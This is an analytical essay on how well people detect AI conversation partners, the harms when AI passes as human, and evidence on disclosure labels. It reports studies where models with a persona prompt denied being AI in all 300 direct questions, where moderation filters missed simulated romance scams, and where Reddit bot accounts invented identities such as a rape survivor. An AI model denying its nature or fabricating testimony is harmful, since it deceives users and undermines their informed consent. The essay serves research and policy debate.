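How often people are right when they call a speaker an AI depends on the base rate, as it does with accusations of lying. Suppose 10% of the speakers in some online setting are AI, and people judge them as Yan and colleagues' participants did. Out of 1,000 speakers, they would label about 32 of the 100 AIs and 248 of the 900 humans as AI. About 11% of those 280 labels would be right, compared with 10% if people had labelled speakers at random. Judging a speaker to be human would be about as uninformative, since it would lower the chance that the speaker was an AI only from 10% to about 9.4%.

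The table repeats the calculation for other base rates, and for the voices and faces in Ivory and colleagues' experiment.

| Share that is AI | "AI" is right: text teammates | "AI" is right: cloned voices | "AI" is right: faces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1% | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| 10% | 11.3% | 11.6% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 53.5% | 54.2% | 68.5% |
| 90% | 91.2% | 91.4% | 95.1% |

Even with faces, which people have some skill at judging, if 10% were AI-generated, people would be wrong four out of five times when they called a face AI. The figures assume that people keep judging the same way as AI becomes more common. On Street's account, they would start to mistake more humans for AI.

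This may already be happening. *AI-human hybrid conversations* (2026), an experiment on group discussions with and without AI participants, found that 61% of people in the discussions without AI believed someone in their group was an AI. The rate is higher than in Yan and colleagues' experiment, partly because participants only had to suspect one member of their group to answer yes. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the idea that people firmly presume a speaker is human even once someone has asked them about it.

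### Does experience with AI help?

Studies disagree on whether experience with AI or other technology helps people tell AI from humans. In Li and colleagues' study, the listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time and those least familiar 64.2%, but younger listeners also did better, so age may explain some of the gap. Zhao and colleagues found that frequent chatbot users were better at picking out GPT-5's response but not the human's, and that frequent use made no difference in either task with GPT-4. Skill with technology helped Pehlivanoglu and colleagues' students very slightly with videos and not at all with faces.

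In live text chats, there is little sign that familiarity with AI helps people detect it. Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between accuracy and knowledge of language models or use of chatbots. In Yan and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between AI literacy and detection was 0.075, too small to distinguish from zero. But each participant judged only two teammates, so the measure of individual skill was very noisy and could have hidden a modest benefit.

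Experience with AI may help people identify it by teaching them to notice particular faults, such as flat intonation. If so, it helps only as long as AI has those faults, and a good persona removes most of them from text.

Shared knowledge may help people tell an AI from a human more than knowledge of AI does. Undergraduates took LLaMa-3.1 with its persona for the human 45% of the time, and online workers did so 65% of the time. UC San Diego's account of the study, *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, suggests that the students could test each other on campus details. Wellyanto and colleagues tested people who knew the human personally. They built a system to imitate one of the paper's authors, using ten years of the author's private messages, and had the author's friends and colleagues chat with both together. The friends picked the real author in 13 of 20 rounds, which is consistent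 with guessing, though 20 rounds could only have revealed a large effect.

The rules of that game banned questions such as what one friend had given another for a birthday, because the researchers feared that these would make it trivial. Levine recommends this kind of check to interviewers, who ask about something they already know and see whether the answer matches. A customer who has never met Jane has no such knowledge to check her answers against.

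### How far "near chance" holds

"Near chance" fairly describes how well people can identify an AI in short text chats when the model has instructions to pass as a person, though people did worse than chance with GPT-4.5 using its persona. It does not describe how well they identify models that write in their default style, or how well they identified the live speech and video systems that researchers tested in 2025 and 2026.

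Newer models have generally been harder to detect in text. The drop in d′ between GPT-4 and GPT-5 is the best evidence for this, because Zhao and colleagues used the same stories and the same method for both. AI speech and video will probably also become harder to detect as developers fix the delays and flat delivery, although the results with faces are a reason not to assume that people's ability to detect AI will decline steadily.

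The effect of suspicion is harder to determine. Ivory and colleagues warn that people outside the laboratory may do considerably worse than their participants, who leaned towards "real" even though they knew that some faces and voices were artificial. That seems right when nothing looks amiss. But suspicion alone adds little, as in the discussions where people thought they saw AI but everyone was human. It helps when it leads someone to ask a question that a person and a machine would answer differently.

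People can often tell from the setting that they are talking to an AI. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 509 people discussed a policy with a chatbot that carried no AI label and made no attempt to seem human. When asked afterwards whom they had been talking to, 98% said an AI chatbot. Almost 30% remembered a nonexistent label. The shop's customer would probably have known too if the chat window had not presented its assistant as Jane.

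## What goes wrong when an AI passes as a person?

The customer who asks Jane about a late parcel gets the refund and suffers no obvious harm from thinking Jane is human. Other people lose their savings through a similar mistake. The harm depends partly on what exactly the person wrongly believes.

Jane's deployer didn't say that Jane is an AI. The customer assumes a person is reading and replying, and although the name Jane encourages the assumption, nobody has lied. The mistake may do very little harm. At worst, the customer might soften a complaint to spare Jane's feelings.

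An AI can pose as a human without imitating anyone in particular, by mentioning its children or its years as a nurse, or by saying it is human when someone asks. The listener then believes that a person with that background is vouching for what they hear, or cares about them. An AI can also pose as a particular person or an official, as when a cloned voice imitates a grandson in trouble or a fake official demands a payment. The victim then believes they are dealing with someone they already trust or have to obey. Believing that the speaker is human is only a small part of this mistake, since a human impostor could do the same damage.

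### Romance fraud

In romance-baiting, a fraudster builds an emotional bond with a stranger over weeks of messages and then steers them into a fake investment. The criminal groups behind these scams mostly operate from compounds in Southeast Asia. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) interviewed five victims and 145 insiders from these groups. Of the insiders, 115 were low-level workers, most of them survivors of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made contact with victims and built trust by text, which a language model could in principle do.

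When the interviews ended in 2025, AI was helping these workers more than replacing them. All 34 insiders whom the researchers asked about AI said they used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish and translate messages and draft replies. The researchers heard of no scam in which AI did all the trust-building, and insiders said trafficked labour was still cheaper. Senior staff took over when it was time to take the victim's money. Most victims of these groups therefore correctly believed that a person was writing to them, but they were mistaken about who it was and what that person wanted.

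To find out whether an AI could build the trust by itself, the researchers recruited volunteers, mostly from a university, for a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer texted with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day over seven days. The volunteers believed both partners were people, but one was an AI agent with a human persona. The human partners had six hours of training, and both partners followed the same general plan. The conversations stayed platonic, an ethics board had approved the deception, and the researchers revealed it at the end. Of the 32 volunteers, 22 finished.

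These participants trusted the AI more overall than the human. A gap this large would arise less than 1% of the time if they trusted both equally (p = 0.007). The difference was clearest for emotional trust and felt connection, while the gap in how reliable the partners seemed could have been chance. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human.

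With 22 participants, that is about ten people against four. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human partners recommended a puzzle app, which may explain part of the gap. The human partners were chatting as part of their ordinary jobs, so they may have made less effort. Participants sent the AI 70% to 80% of their messages. The experiment is good evidence that an AI can win people's trust within a week while they think it is human, but it provides little evidence about whether an AI would outdo an experienced fraudster.

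Some participants had doubts. One asked whether the partner was using AI to answer. The partner replied that he was typing between work projects, and the participant believed him. The participant later wrote, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real." This participant had gone from belief to suspicion and back, as Levine's theory describes.

Yet when the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see something as obvious once one knows it. That could explain why the clues now seemed obvious, but not why participants picked the right partner. They must have had usable evidence but little reason to use it during the week. Choosing between two familiar partners is easier than judging one alone, but the result still suggests that a simple notice would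 have made a large difference.

The researchers also tested whether developers' safeguards would stop a model from hiding what it was. They gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 the agent's system prompt, which included the persona and an instruction not to reveal that it was an AI. Then they asked each model directly whether it was a human or an AI, using five wordings that ranged from "Are you a bot?" to an appeal that deceiving people with AI is unethical. They tried each wording 20 times per model, and no model disclosed that it was an AI in any of the 300 attempts.

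In the test, a single instruction from the deployer was enough to override the safeguard, even when the user asked plainly and gave a moral reason. The test does not show how a model answers without an instruction to hide that it is an AI, and all three models date from 2024 or 2025.

Software that screens messages for harmful content did not help either. The researchers ran three developers' filters on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations. The filters flagged only a few, each time because of an innocent message. By contrast, one of the filters, Llama Guard 3, flagged 98% of simulated tax scams. Tax scams contain threats and demands, whereas the early messages in a romance scam are merely friendly. They are wrong because of who is writing and why, which a filter cannot detect from the text.

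### The Zurich experiment

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People on the forum post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to anyone who makes them reconsider. The researchers wanted to know how persuasive AI is among people who do not know they are in an experiment. They did not ask members or moderators for permission, and the forum's rules banned AI-generated comments.

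Their withdrawn draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes three kinds of reply, which they assigned to posts at random. Some replies used only the post itself. Others came from a model trained to imitate comments that had earned deltas. For the rest, a separate model first inferred the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports that the instructions for this profiling falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

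Retraction Watch reported in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) that the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit let the moderators release them. The accounts claimed a social, professional or personal identity in 43% of these comments and appealed to first-hand experience in 65%. So at most about a third of the comments did neither and left readers to assume that a person was writing.

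Replies based on the post alone earned a delta 17% of the time, those that also used a profile 18%, and those from the imitating model 9%, compared with 3% for ordinary members. Profiling people therefore added almost nothing. The researchers commented on 1,061 posts, but these rates cover only the 478 that weren't later deleted. The Decoder gives totals of 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, or about 8%. The comparison with members also favors the AI, because the system drafted 16 replies to each post and submitted only the one that another model ranked best, while the human figure covers every direct reply, including careless ones.

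The researchers did not disclose the AI in any comment, so the experiment cannot show whether passing as human made the comments more persuasive. According to the draft, no user raised a concern that AI had written them. That fits the evidence that people rarely recognize AI-written text, although readers may have suspected it without saying so.

The researchers contacted the moderators in March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. The researchers apologised for breaking the rule but argued that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the question was important enough to justify it. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning. It at first defended publication,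 arguing that the findings were important and the risks minimal, but the researchers later decided not to publish.

A faculty ethics committee had reviewed the plan. The university told 404 Media that the committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. Its advice was not binding. The committee has since said it will review such studies more strictly and coordinate with online communities beforehand.

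In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst argued that people who take part in a study are providing a service, so researchers have to tell them about the risks, even low ones. On this view, the experiment wronged the members whether or not it upset anyone. Researchers can sometimes ask for consent without revealing who is talking to an AI. In the experiments behind *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), all participants agreed to take part without learning whether their partner was human or AI. The Zurich team went to Reddit because people who have signed up for a study may behave differently from people on a forum, but the team could have addressed that by asking the forum's moderators first.

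When an AI writes a comment that begins "I am a sexual assault survivor", it offers as evidence an experience that never happened, and any reader it persuades has relied on false testimony. Some readers of Retraction Watch saw little harm in AI-written comments, because an argument has its effect through its words, whoever wrote them. That is a fair point about a comment that relies only on reasoning, as one about teachers' pay might.

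### What the fraud figures count

The most recent official figures for the United States are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time. There were 22,364 of them out of about a million complaints, with losses of $893 million.

| Type of fraud | Total losses, 2025 | Losses in AI-related complaints | AI-related share |
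|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8,649 million | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3,047 million | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and confidence | $929 million | $19 million | 2.0% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 0.9% |
| All reported internet crime | $20,877 million | $893 million | 4.3% |

A complaint counts as "AI-related" if it mentions AI, so the category would include both a cloned voice and a fake fund that promised its investors AI-driven trading. The count leaves out victims who never realised that AI was involved. The FBI argues that there are many of these, because total investment losses were much larger than those in AI-related complaints. But the same gap would exist if most investment scams did not use AI.

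Complaints reveal little about AI's role in romance fraud. Only 626 of 23,159 complaints (2.7%) mention AI, even though every insider whom Gressel and colleagues asked about it reported using ChatGPT daily. Victims can hardly report that a fraudster used AI to polish a message if they never saw it happen. Even if they could, we wouldn't know how many of them would have lost the money to a fraudster with less polished messages.

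Reported losses from impersonating a particular person are smaller still. Victims reported losing just over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a loved one in an emergency. This figure is not good evidence that such scams are rare, because many victims may not report them or may never learn that the voice was synthetic.

### Do people now doubt real people?

After the Zurich experiment came to light, Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether the forum's members would still trust that they were talking to people, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they did not. If she is right to worry, hidden AI also harms people who had no part in it, because others start to doubt that they are human.

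Participants in *PeerPen* (2026), a study of an AI writing aid for people who answer posts in online mental health groups, predicted that if such aids became widely available, readers would come to doubt even replies written without help. *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) cites earlier research suggesting that suspicion of automation can lower trust between people whether or not anyone used AI.

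In real cases, too, people have suspected others of being AI. Some people in *AI-human hybrid conversations* suspected an AI in their all-human groups. Users of Sora, an app for AI-generated videos, wrote that all the comments must be from bots, according to *User Negotiations of Authenticity, Ownership, and Governance on AI-Generated Video Platforms* (2025). *RealityTest* (2026), a study of how people probe whether they are talking to an AI, lists a Reddit thread by someone whose match on a dating app took them for a bot and stopped replying.

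None of this shows that such doubts are growing, which would take a record of suspicion over several years. *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026) analyses such a record for Twitter, made up of more than a million checks that people ran between 2020 and 2023 with Botometer, a free service that estimates how likely an account is to be automated. People mostly checked ordinary, established accounts. The median account was 1,418 days old, about twice the age of Twitter accounts in general, and had four times as many followers. The suspicion had some basis, since accounts that many people suspected had higher bot scores and were suspended more often. Suspicion also responded to the news, rising most sharply during Elon Musk's dispute with Twitter over bots in 2022. But the record ends in June 2023, too early to show much about the effect of language models.

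Counting public accusations would be a poor substitute, because people can call someone a bot as an insult without believing it. Elmas cites research on Twitter which found that people increasingly do this to discredit others in political arguments.

Some doubt about real people is also reasonable. One Retraction Watch reader remarked that the trust the experiment broke had been misplaced to begin with, and where a tenth of the speakers are AI, it is sensible to wonder about each of them. But this doubt can harm people who have done nothing wrong, such as a real survivor whose account readers now assume is also made up. That harm is plausible and there are examples like it, but it is not yet clear from the evidence how common it is.

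### Who would follow a disclosure rule?

The shop could correct its customers' mistake with one line at the top of the chat window telling them that they are dealing with an AI. This is called identity disclosure. A rule requiring it would work best on businesses like this one, which have a reputation to protect and don't need to deceive their customers. It would also stop them from giving an assistant a fictional childhood to make it more likeable, or at least ensure that customers knew the childhood was fictional.

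The Zurich researchers are a harder case because they worked for a respected university, knew that the forum banned AI-generated comments, and posted them anyway. The ban at least gave the moderators and Reddit clear grounds to act afterwards, but they could act only because the researchers came forward.

Fraudsters already break the law and would ignore a disclosure rule too. A rule for developers might affect some of them, because the groups in Gressel and colleagues' interviews relied on a commercial model. If that model never denied being an AI, whatever its system prompt said, it would be much harder to use for a fully automated romance scam. But fraudsters could switch to a modified open model. The rule also wouldn't help where a worker copies the model's text into a chat, because a victim who asks "Are you a bot?" is asking the worker, who can truthfully say no.

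Disclosure by honest businesses might even make impostors more convincing. In an experiment by Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan that Elmas cites, labelling some content as AI-generated made the unlabelled content near it seem more authentic. If people get used to seeing a notice whenever they deal with an AI, they may take a missing notice as a sign that they are talking to a person. That would help people who are now mistaken for bots, but it would help a fraudster's undisclosed AI just as much.

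## What changes when people are told they are dealing with an AI?

Telling Jane's customer that Jane is an AI might make the customer curter or quicker to ask for a human, so a shop that expects this has a reason to leave the notice out. Researchers usually measure such effects by giving people the same service, message or game partner and telling them different things about its source. If people respond less well when they believe the source is an AI, the difference is the disclosure penalty. Estimates range from a loss of four-fifths of a chatbot's sales to no detectable effect.

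### Sales and dispatch calls

*Frontiers: Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports the largest estimate of the effect of disclosure. The study randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a tightly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. Chatbots that did not identify themselves sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When customers were told at the start that the caller was a chatbot, purchases fell by more than 79.7%. These customers were curt and thought the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. The drop in purchases was smaller when the disclosure came later and among customers with experience of AI.

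A newer field experiment found a much smaller effect. Xu, Dai and Yan (2025), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, worked with a platform that matches truck drivers with loads, whose voice chatbot called 11,000 drivers. Telling drivers at the start of the call that they were talking to a chatbot made them about 11% less likely to respond. Adding interjections and filler words to the chatbot's speech made them 5.6% more likely to respond and 10.1% more likely to show interest in the order. These additions helped even when the chatbot had identified itself, so they can't work only by making drivers think it is human.

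The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that the penalty has shrunk. Answering a call is a much smaller commitment than buying a financial product, and a dispatcher offers work that the driver may want. Jane's customer is more like the driver, because the customer came to the shop for help with a parcel, so the 80% figure is a poor guide to the penalty for disclosure there.

### Cooperation with a known AI

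Cooperation experiments often use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, each player earns 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 37 and the other player earns nothing. Each player is tempted to defect, although both earn more when both cooperate than when both defect.

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, had 698 people play at least 50 rounds with a human or a bot. They told about half the players the truth about their partner and the rest the opposite, to separate the effect of the partner's behaviour from that of the label. Players cooperated in 46% of rounds with bots and 41% with humans, whatever they believed about their partner. But believing the partner was a bot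 lowered cooperation by about ten percentage points, which wiped out the bots' advantage. Telling another 190 players that people do better if they treat the bot as a human made essentially no difference.

In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) let people chat with GPT-5.2 before playing repeated games against it. Among their 234 participants, cooperation with the AI was 49% without chat, 84% with one chat before each game, and 85% with a chat before every round. The last figure was about eight points higher than cooperation between two humans who could also chat before every round, but by the last three of the seven games the gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

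A known AI can therefore win as much cooperation as a person. But GPT-5.2 was also a better partner than most people. It opened with cooperation in at least nine games out of ten and rarely defected first. Players might have cooperated with it even more if they had thought it was human, so disclosure may still have a downside.

An AI that cooperates does not always win people's cooperation, either. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 1,152 participants in which AI agents had a selfish, a cooperative or a "fair" persona. The fair agents weighed the common good but slightly favoured themselves, and sometimes broke their promises. Players knew when their partner was an AI and exchanged messages with it before choosing. They cooperated with fair agents about as much as people did with each other, but about half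 a standard deviation less with the purely cooperative agents. Players met a new partner every round, so they could exploit a generous agent without suffering for it later, whereas Anwar and Georgalos's players faced the same AI repeatedly, and it punished defection. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment without telling players what their partners were, the main results were the same.

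The penalty also depends on the players and the kind of game. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, 49% of Americans cooperated with a human in a prisoner's dilemma and 36% with an AI, while in Japan the figures were 41% and 42%. The American gap is only just larger than chance would explain. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) grouped three people with a bot, labelled either human or AI, in a game where members could contribute to a common pool. People's contributions followed the group's behaviour rather than the label. They received feedback only on the group as a whole, so they had little chance to treat the bot differently.

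### Sympathy from an AI

People judge a sympathetic reply both by what it says and by who they think wrote it. In *AI can help people feel heard* (Yin, Jia and Wakslak, 2024), participants described a difficult situation in their own lives and received a reply from a person or an AI, with a label that might be true or false. AI replies made them feel more heard and better understood, but they rated replies lower when the label said "AI". *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* reports that the two effects cancelled out, so that people felt equally heard by an AI and a person when the labels were accurate.

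In nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, Matan Rubin, Anat Perry and colleagues found that people rated identical AI-written messages as more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them (Hebrew University of Jerusalem, *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, 2025).

*Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice* reports an experiment in which 1,050 people rated medical advice labelled as coming from a human, an AI, or a human using AI. Compared with the "human" label, the "AI" label lowered ratings of empathy by 0.27 standard deviations and of reliability by 0.28. With differences of this size, a randomly chosen rating of "human" advice would be higher than one of "AI" advice about 58% of the time. Advice labelled as coming from a human using AI was rated as low as advice labelled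 as coming from an AI alone. The label had no effect on how easy people found the advice to understand, which they could judge by reading it.

Yet people who know a reply comes from an AI may still like it better than a human's. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026) let participants choose before each reply whether it would come from a human or an AI, and always honoured the choice. Across four studies, people chose the human 57% to 62% of the time, according to *The AI empathy paradox*, a summary on Inzlicht's website. But when they chose the AI, they rated its replies as better and more effortful. People rated the AI only when they had chosen it, perhaps because they were in the mood for it, so its ratings may be somewhat inflated.

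### People who admit to using AI

Disclosure can also reduce trust in a person who used AI as a tool. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann tested this in 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants. Ober (2025) reports in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* that students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted graphic designers 20% less. Trust still fell when the person said they had used AI only for proofreading or that a human had checked the result. Participants who often used AI themselves reacted the same way.

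In a later paper, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), Schilke and Reimann tried to find out why. They asked 94 people to imagine working in a warehouse and showed them a letter in which the managing director dismissed a colleague. Those who learned that he had drafted it with ChatGPT trusted him less than the others did (2.38 against 2.81, a difference of 0.46 standard deviations). They also rated him as less committed and less authentic, and his way of working as less typical. They gave all these ratings after learning about ChatGPT, so we cannot tell from the experiment which judgement led to which. But it seems natural to resent a manager for using ChatGPT to avoid the effort of writing such a letter.

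Trust fell most when someone else exposed the use of AI. People who expect to be found out are therefore better off disclosing it themselves, but readers so rarely recognise AI-written text that many people could expect to go undetected if they said nothing. Disclosure may also matter less in some kinds of work than in others. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) varied how much detail news articles gave about their use of AI and found that only some disclosures lowered readers' trust.

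### Why a label may not weaken an argument

People who think less of an AI as a source might also believe it less. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,601 Americans in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*. Each participant gave a view on one of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes, then read a message in favour of it and gave their view again. GPT-4o wrote all the messages, but the researchers told some participants that the author was an expert AI model, told others that it was a human policy expert, and told the rest nothing about the author.

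The messages raised support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Support rose by 1.04 points less with the AI label than with the human one, and by 0.11 points more with the AI label than with none. Both differences could easily be chance, even though nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it. The labels also made no detectable difference to how accurate people thought the message was or whether they would share it. The AI label might still reduce the effect by up to about 18%, since the 95% confidence interval for the comparison with unlabelled messages runs from −1.73 to 1.96 points. Among older participants, support rose by about three points less with the AI label than with the human one.

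Other studies have found that labels matter more. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of this research, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when they were labeled as written by an AI. But Gallegos and colleagues point out that how persuasive people judge an argument to be often differs from how much it actually persuades them. In another study in the survey, people who learned that an AI had written some advice thought the source less competent, but they rated the advice just as highly and were as willing to use it.

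This is probably because an argument gives readers something to assess for themselves, so they rely less on what they know about its source, as in Street's account of lie detection. Gallegos and colleagues' messages cited evidence and experts, so readers did not have to take the AI's word for much. A headline gives readers much less to assess. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) found, with 4,976 British and American participants, that the label made headlines seem less accurate, whether they were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. Participants assumed the label meant that no human had been involved, not that the headline was false.

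On this explanation, a label should most weaken claims that depend on who is speaking. It would have exposed the invented experiences in the Zurich experiment. Gallegos and colleagues also expect a label to weaken personal, human-sounding messages more, though they didn't test any. A label is therefore a reasonable protection against false testimony, but a weak one against a misleading argument whose flaws the reader can't see.

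### Notices that people stop noticing

In most of these experiments, participants saw a single label and had good reason to pay attention to it. Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who failed an attention check. A customer who sees the same line above every chat window may soon stop reading it, as people do with cookie banners. This is habituation, in which people respond less to something that keeps recurring without consequence.

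Experiments with one exposure cannot measure how people's responses to a notice change as they see it repeatedly. Asking people afterwards whether they saw a notice is unreliable, because some people who talked to the unlabelled policy chatbot remembered a label. A better test would follow the same customers over months and periodically check what they believed about the speaker.

If people got used to AI notices and stopped reading them, it would not always matter. A customer who already knows that a shop's assistant is an AI does not need to read the notice again. The danger is greater when people deal with both AIs and humans, because they may miss the notice when they don't already know that they are dealing with an AI. Repeated reminders in companion apps have the further problem that users usually know already.

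Habituation also makes it hard to interpret a shrinking penalty for disclosure. If a shop's sales recover a year after it adds an AI notice, its customers may have come to accept AI, or they may have stopped noticing that they are dealing with one.

### What a missing label suggests

Labels can also make unlabelled material seem more authentic, as in Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan's experiment. Altay and Gilardi's result suggests another way this could happen. If a label lowers belief in a true headline, an unlabelled false headline beside it could seem more believable by comparison.

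People are partly right to infer that an unlabelled speaker is human. When honest businesses label their AIs, a missing label is good evidence that the speaker is a person. Suppose a platform has 1,000 speakers: 500 people, 450 AIs run by honest businesses and 50 AIs run by fraudsters. With no labels, half of the speakers are human. If the honest businesses label their AIs and the fraudsters don't, 500 of the 550 unlabelled speakers, or 91%, are human.

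The absence of an AI label is bad evidence that a speaker is honest. Suppose a platform has 500 people, all honest, 450 honest AIs and 50 fraudulent AIs. When the honest AIs label themselves and the fraudulent ones don't, the share of fraudsters among unlabelled speakers rises from 5% (50 of 1,000) to 9% (50 of 550). Users who assume that an unlabelled speaker is a person will usually be right, but they would be mistaken to trust that speaker more as a result. Platforms could reduce this danger by enforcing the labelling rule against fraudsters.

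### Prejudice, or a choice about whom to deal with?

One reading of the disclosure penalty is that prejudice against AI leads people to reject good service. In Luo and colleagues' study, customers thought the chatbot ignorant once they knew it was a chatbot, although undisclosed chatbots sold as well as proficient workers. In Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues' game, players who cooperated less with bots tended to earn less, so the prejudice may have cost them money. On this reading, concealment helps people get a benefit they would otherwise refuse for no good reason.

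The other reading is that people care whom they are dealing with, and the label lets them act on it. Sales measure whether the company got what it wanted. Some customers may listen to a caller, or even buy, because they don't want to be rude to a person, and a customer who hangs up on a chatbot has not necessarily lost anything. Studies of empathy support this reading more clearly. Wenger and colleagues' participants mostly chose a human even though they rated the AI's replies more highly, and *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review of such studies, reports that people still prefer human empathy when they have to wait for it. They seem to want someone to care about them, and good wording can't provide that.

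The games also give some support to this second reading. Anwar and Georgalos cite earlier research in which people expected an AI to cooperate as much as a human, but cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it. Those players felt they owed the AI less even though they hadn't underestimated it, and that is hard to call a prejudice unless the AI has interests that they ignored.

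A mistaken belief about quality should fade as AI improves and people get used to it, while a preference for people need not. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled 440 comparisons of how consumers respond to AI and to humans, from studies with 76,142 participants. On average people responded less favourably to AI, by 0.21 standard deviations. The paper's online analysis, *Descriptive Statistics*, breaks the gap down by period and by type of response:

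| Type of response | 2015–2019 | 2020 onwards |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive (thoughts and judgements) | −0.31 | 0.02 |
| Affective (feelings) | −0.60 | −0.17 |
| Behavioural | −0.32 | −0.19 |
| All responses | −0.42 | −0.12 |

In the later studies, people no longer judged AI less favourably than humans, but they still felt and acted less favourably towards it. This is roughly what we would expect if the mistaken beliefs were fading and a preference remained. The evidence is limited, because the studies end in 2023 and only about 5% of the comparisons come from field studies. The gap also disappeared when the human alternative was not an expert, so the preference is partly for expertise.

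Both readings are probably right about different cases. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes a review of 163 studies in which people's preferences depended on how capable they thought the AI was and how far they felt the task called for personal treatment. Customers can be wrong about the AI's capability, and a shop could correct them by showing how well Jane handles refunds. Whether a task calls for personal treatment is mostly a matter of what the customer wants. Late disclosure softened the penalty in Luo and colleagues' experiment. It gives a sceptical customer time to see that the service is good, but a customer who wanted to talk to a person doesn't find out until much of the conversation is over.

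Some customers might accept not knowing whether they are dealing with an AI in return for smoother service, and a shop could in principle let them decide. They would have to agree in advance to a general policy because, as Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues point out, an AI cannot ask a customer for permission to pass as human without revealing that it is an AI.

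## Do these findings justify a duty to disclose?

A shop that expects to lose customers by labelling Jane as an AI will ask why it should have to. The argument from the evidence on trust to a duty of disclosure has five premises:

1. People presume that a fluent conversation partner is human.
2. When the partner is an AI, they seldom notice.
3. This mistake affects their interests, or what they can be said to have consented to.
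4. The developer or deployer can correct the mistake cheaply.
5. Someone who sets up a conversation in which others will make such a mistake, and who can correct it cheaply, should have to do so.

If all five premises are true, developers and deployers should have to disclose that their systems are AI. The first four are mostly matters of fact. Premise 5 is a moral claim that no experiment can establish, but some existing laws seem to rely on something like it. In *Turing's Red Flag*, the AI researcher Toby Walsh (2015) points out that in many American states, and in countries such as Australia and Germany, anyone who is about to record a phone call must tell the other person. Without that notice, which takes one sentence at the start of the call, people would normally assume that nobody was recording them, would be unable to hear that someone was, and might say things they would otherwise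 have kept to themselves.

### A presumption about speakers

Truth-default theory does not establish premise 1, because it concerns the honesty of statements, and an undisclosed AI may state nothing false. The theory would cover the customer's mistake about Jane only if Jane counted as having told the customer "I am a person", and Levine's experiments don't test that.

The premise needs its own evidence, and there is much less of it. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (2021), which covers the ways people ask whether they are talking to a machine, suggests only that a user "might mindlessly assume" a highly capable social machine is human. People don't seem to make this mistake when the setting makes it obvious that they are talking to an AI, since nearly everyone who discussed a policy with an unlabelled chatbot knew what it was. Walsh once made the opposite mistake when he guessed that a self-service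 checkout used an algorithm to recognise different fruit. The friend who had asked him how it worked pointed to a screen that showed a human operator doing the work over CCTV.

People probably assume they are dealing with whatever usually does the job, whether that is a human or a machine. Premise 1 is therefore plausible only in settings where the speaker has usually been human and nothing suggests otherwise, such as a phone call, a dating app or a chat window signed "Jane". It isn't plausible for an app that people download in order to talk to an AI.

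### What the mistake costs, and what it costs to correct

Premise 2 holds for short text chats with a model instructed to pass as human, but holds less well for the live speech and video systems researchers have tested. How far Premise 3 is true depends on what the person wanted. It clearly applies to someone who falls in love with a persona, but barely to someone who wants a refund.

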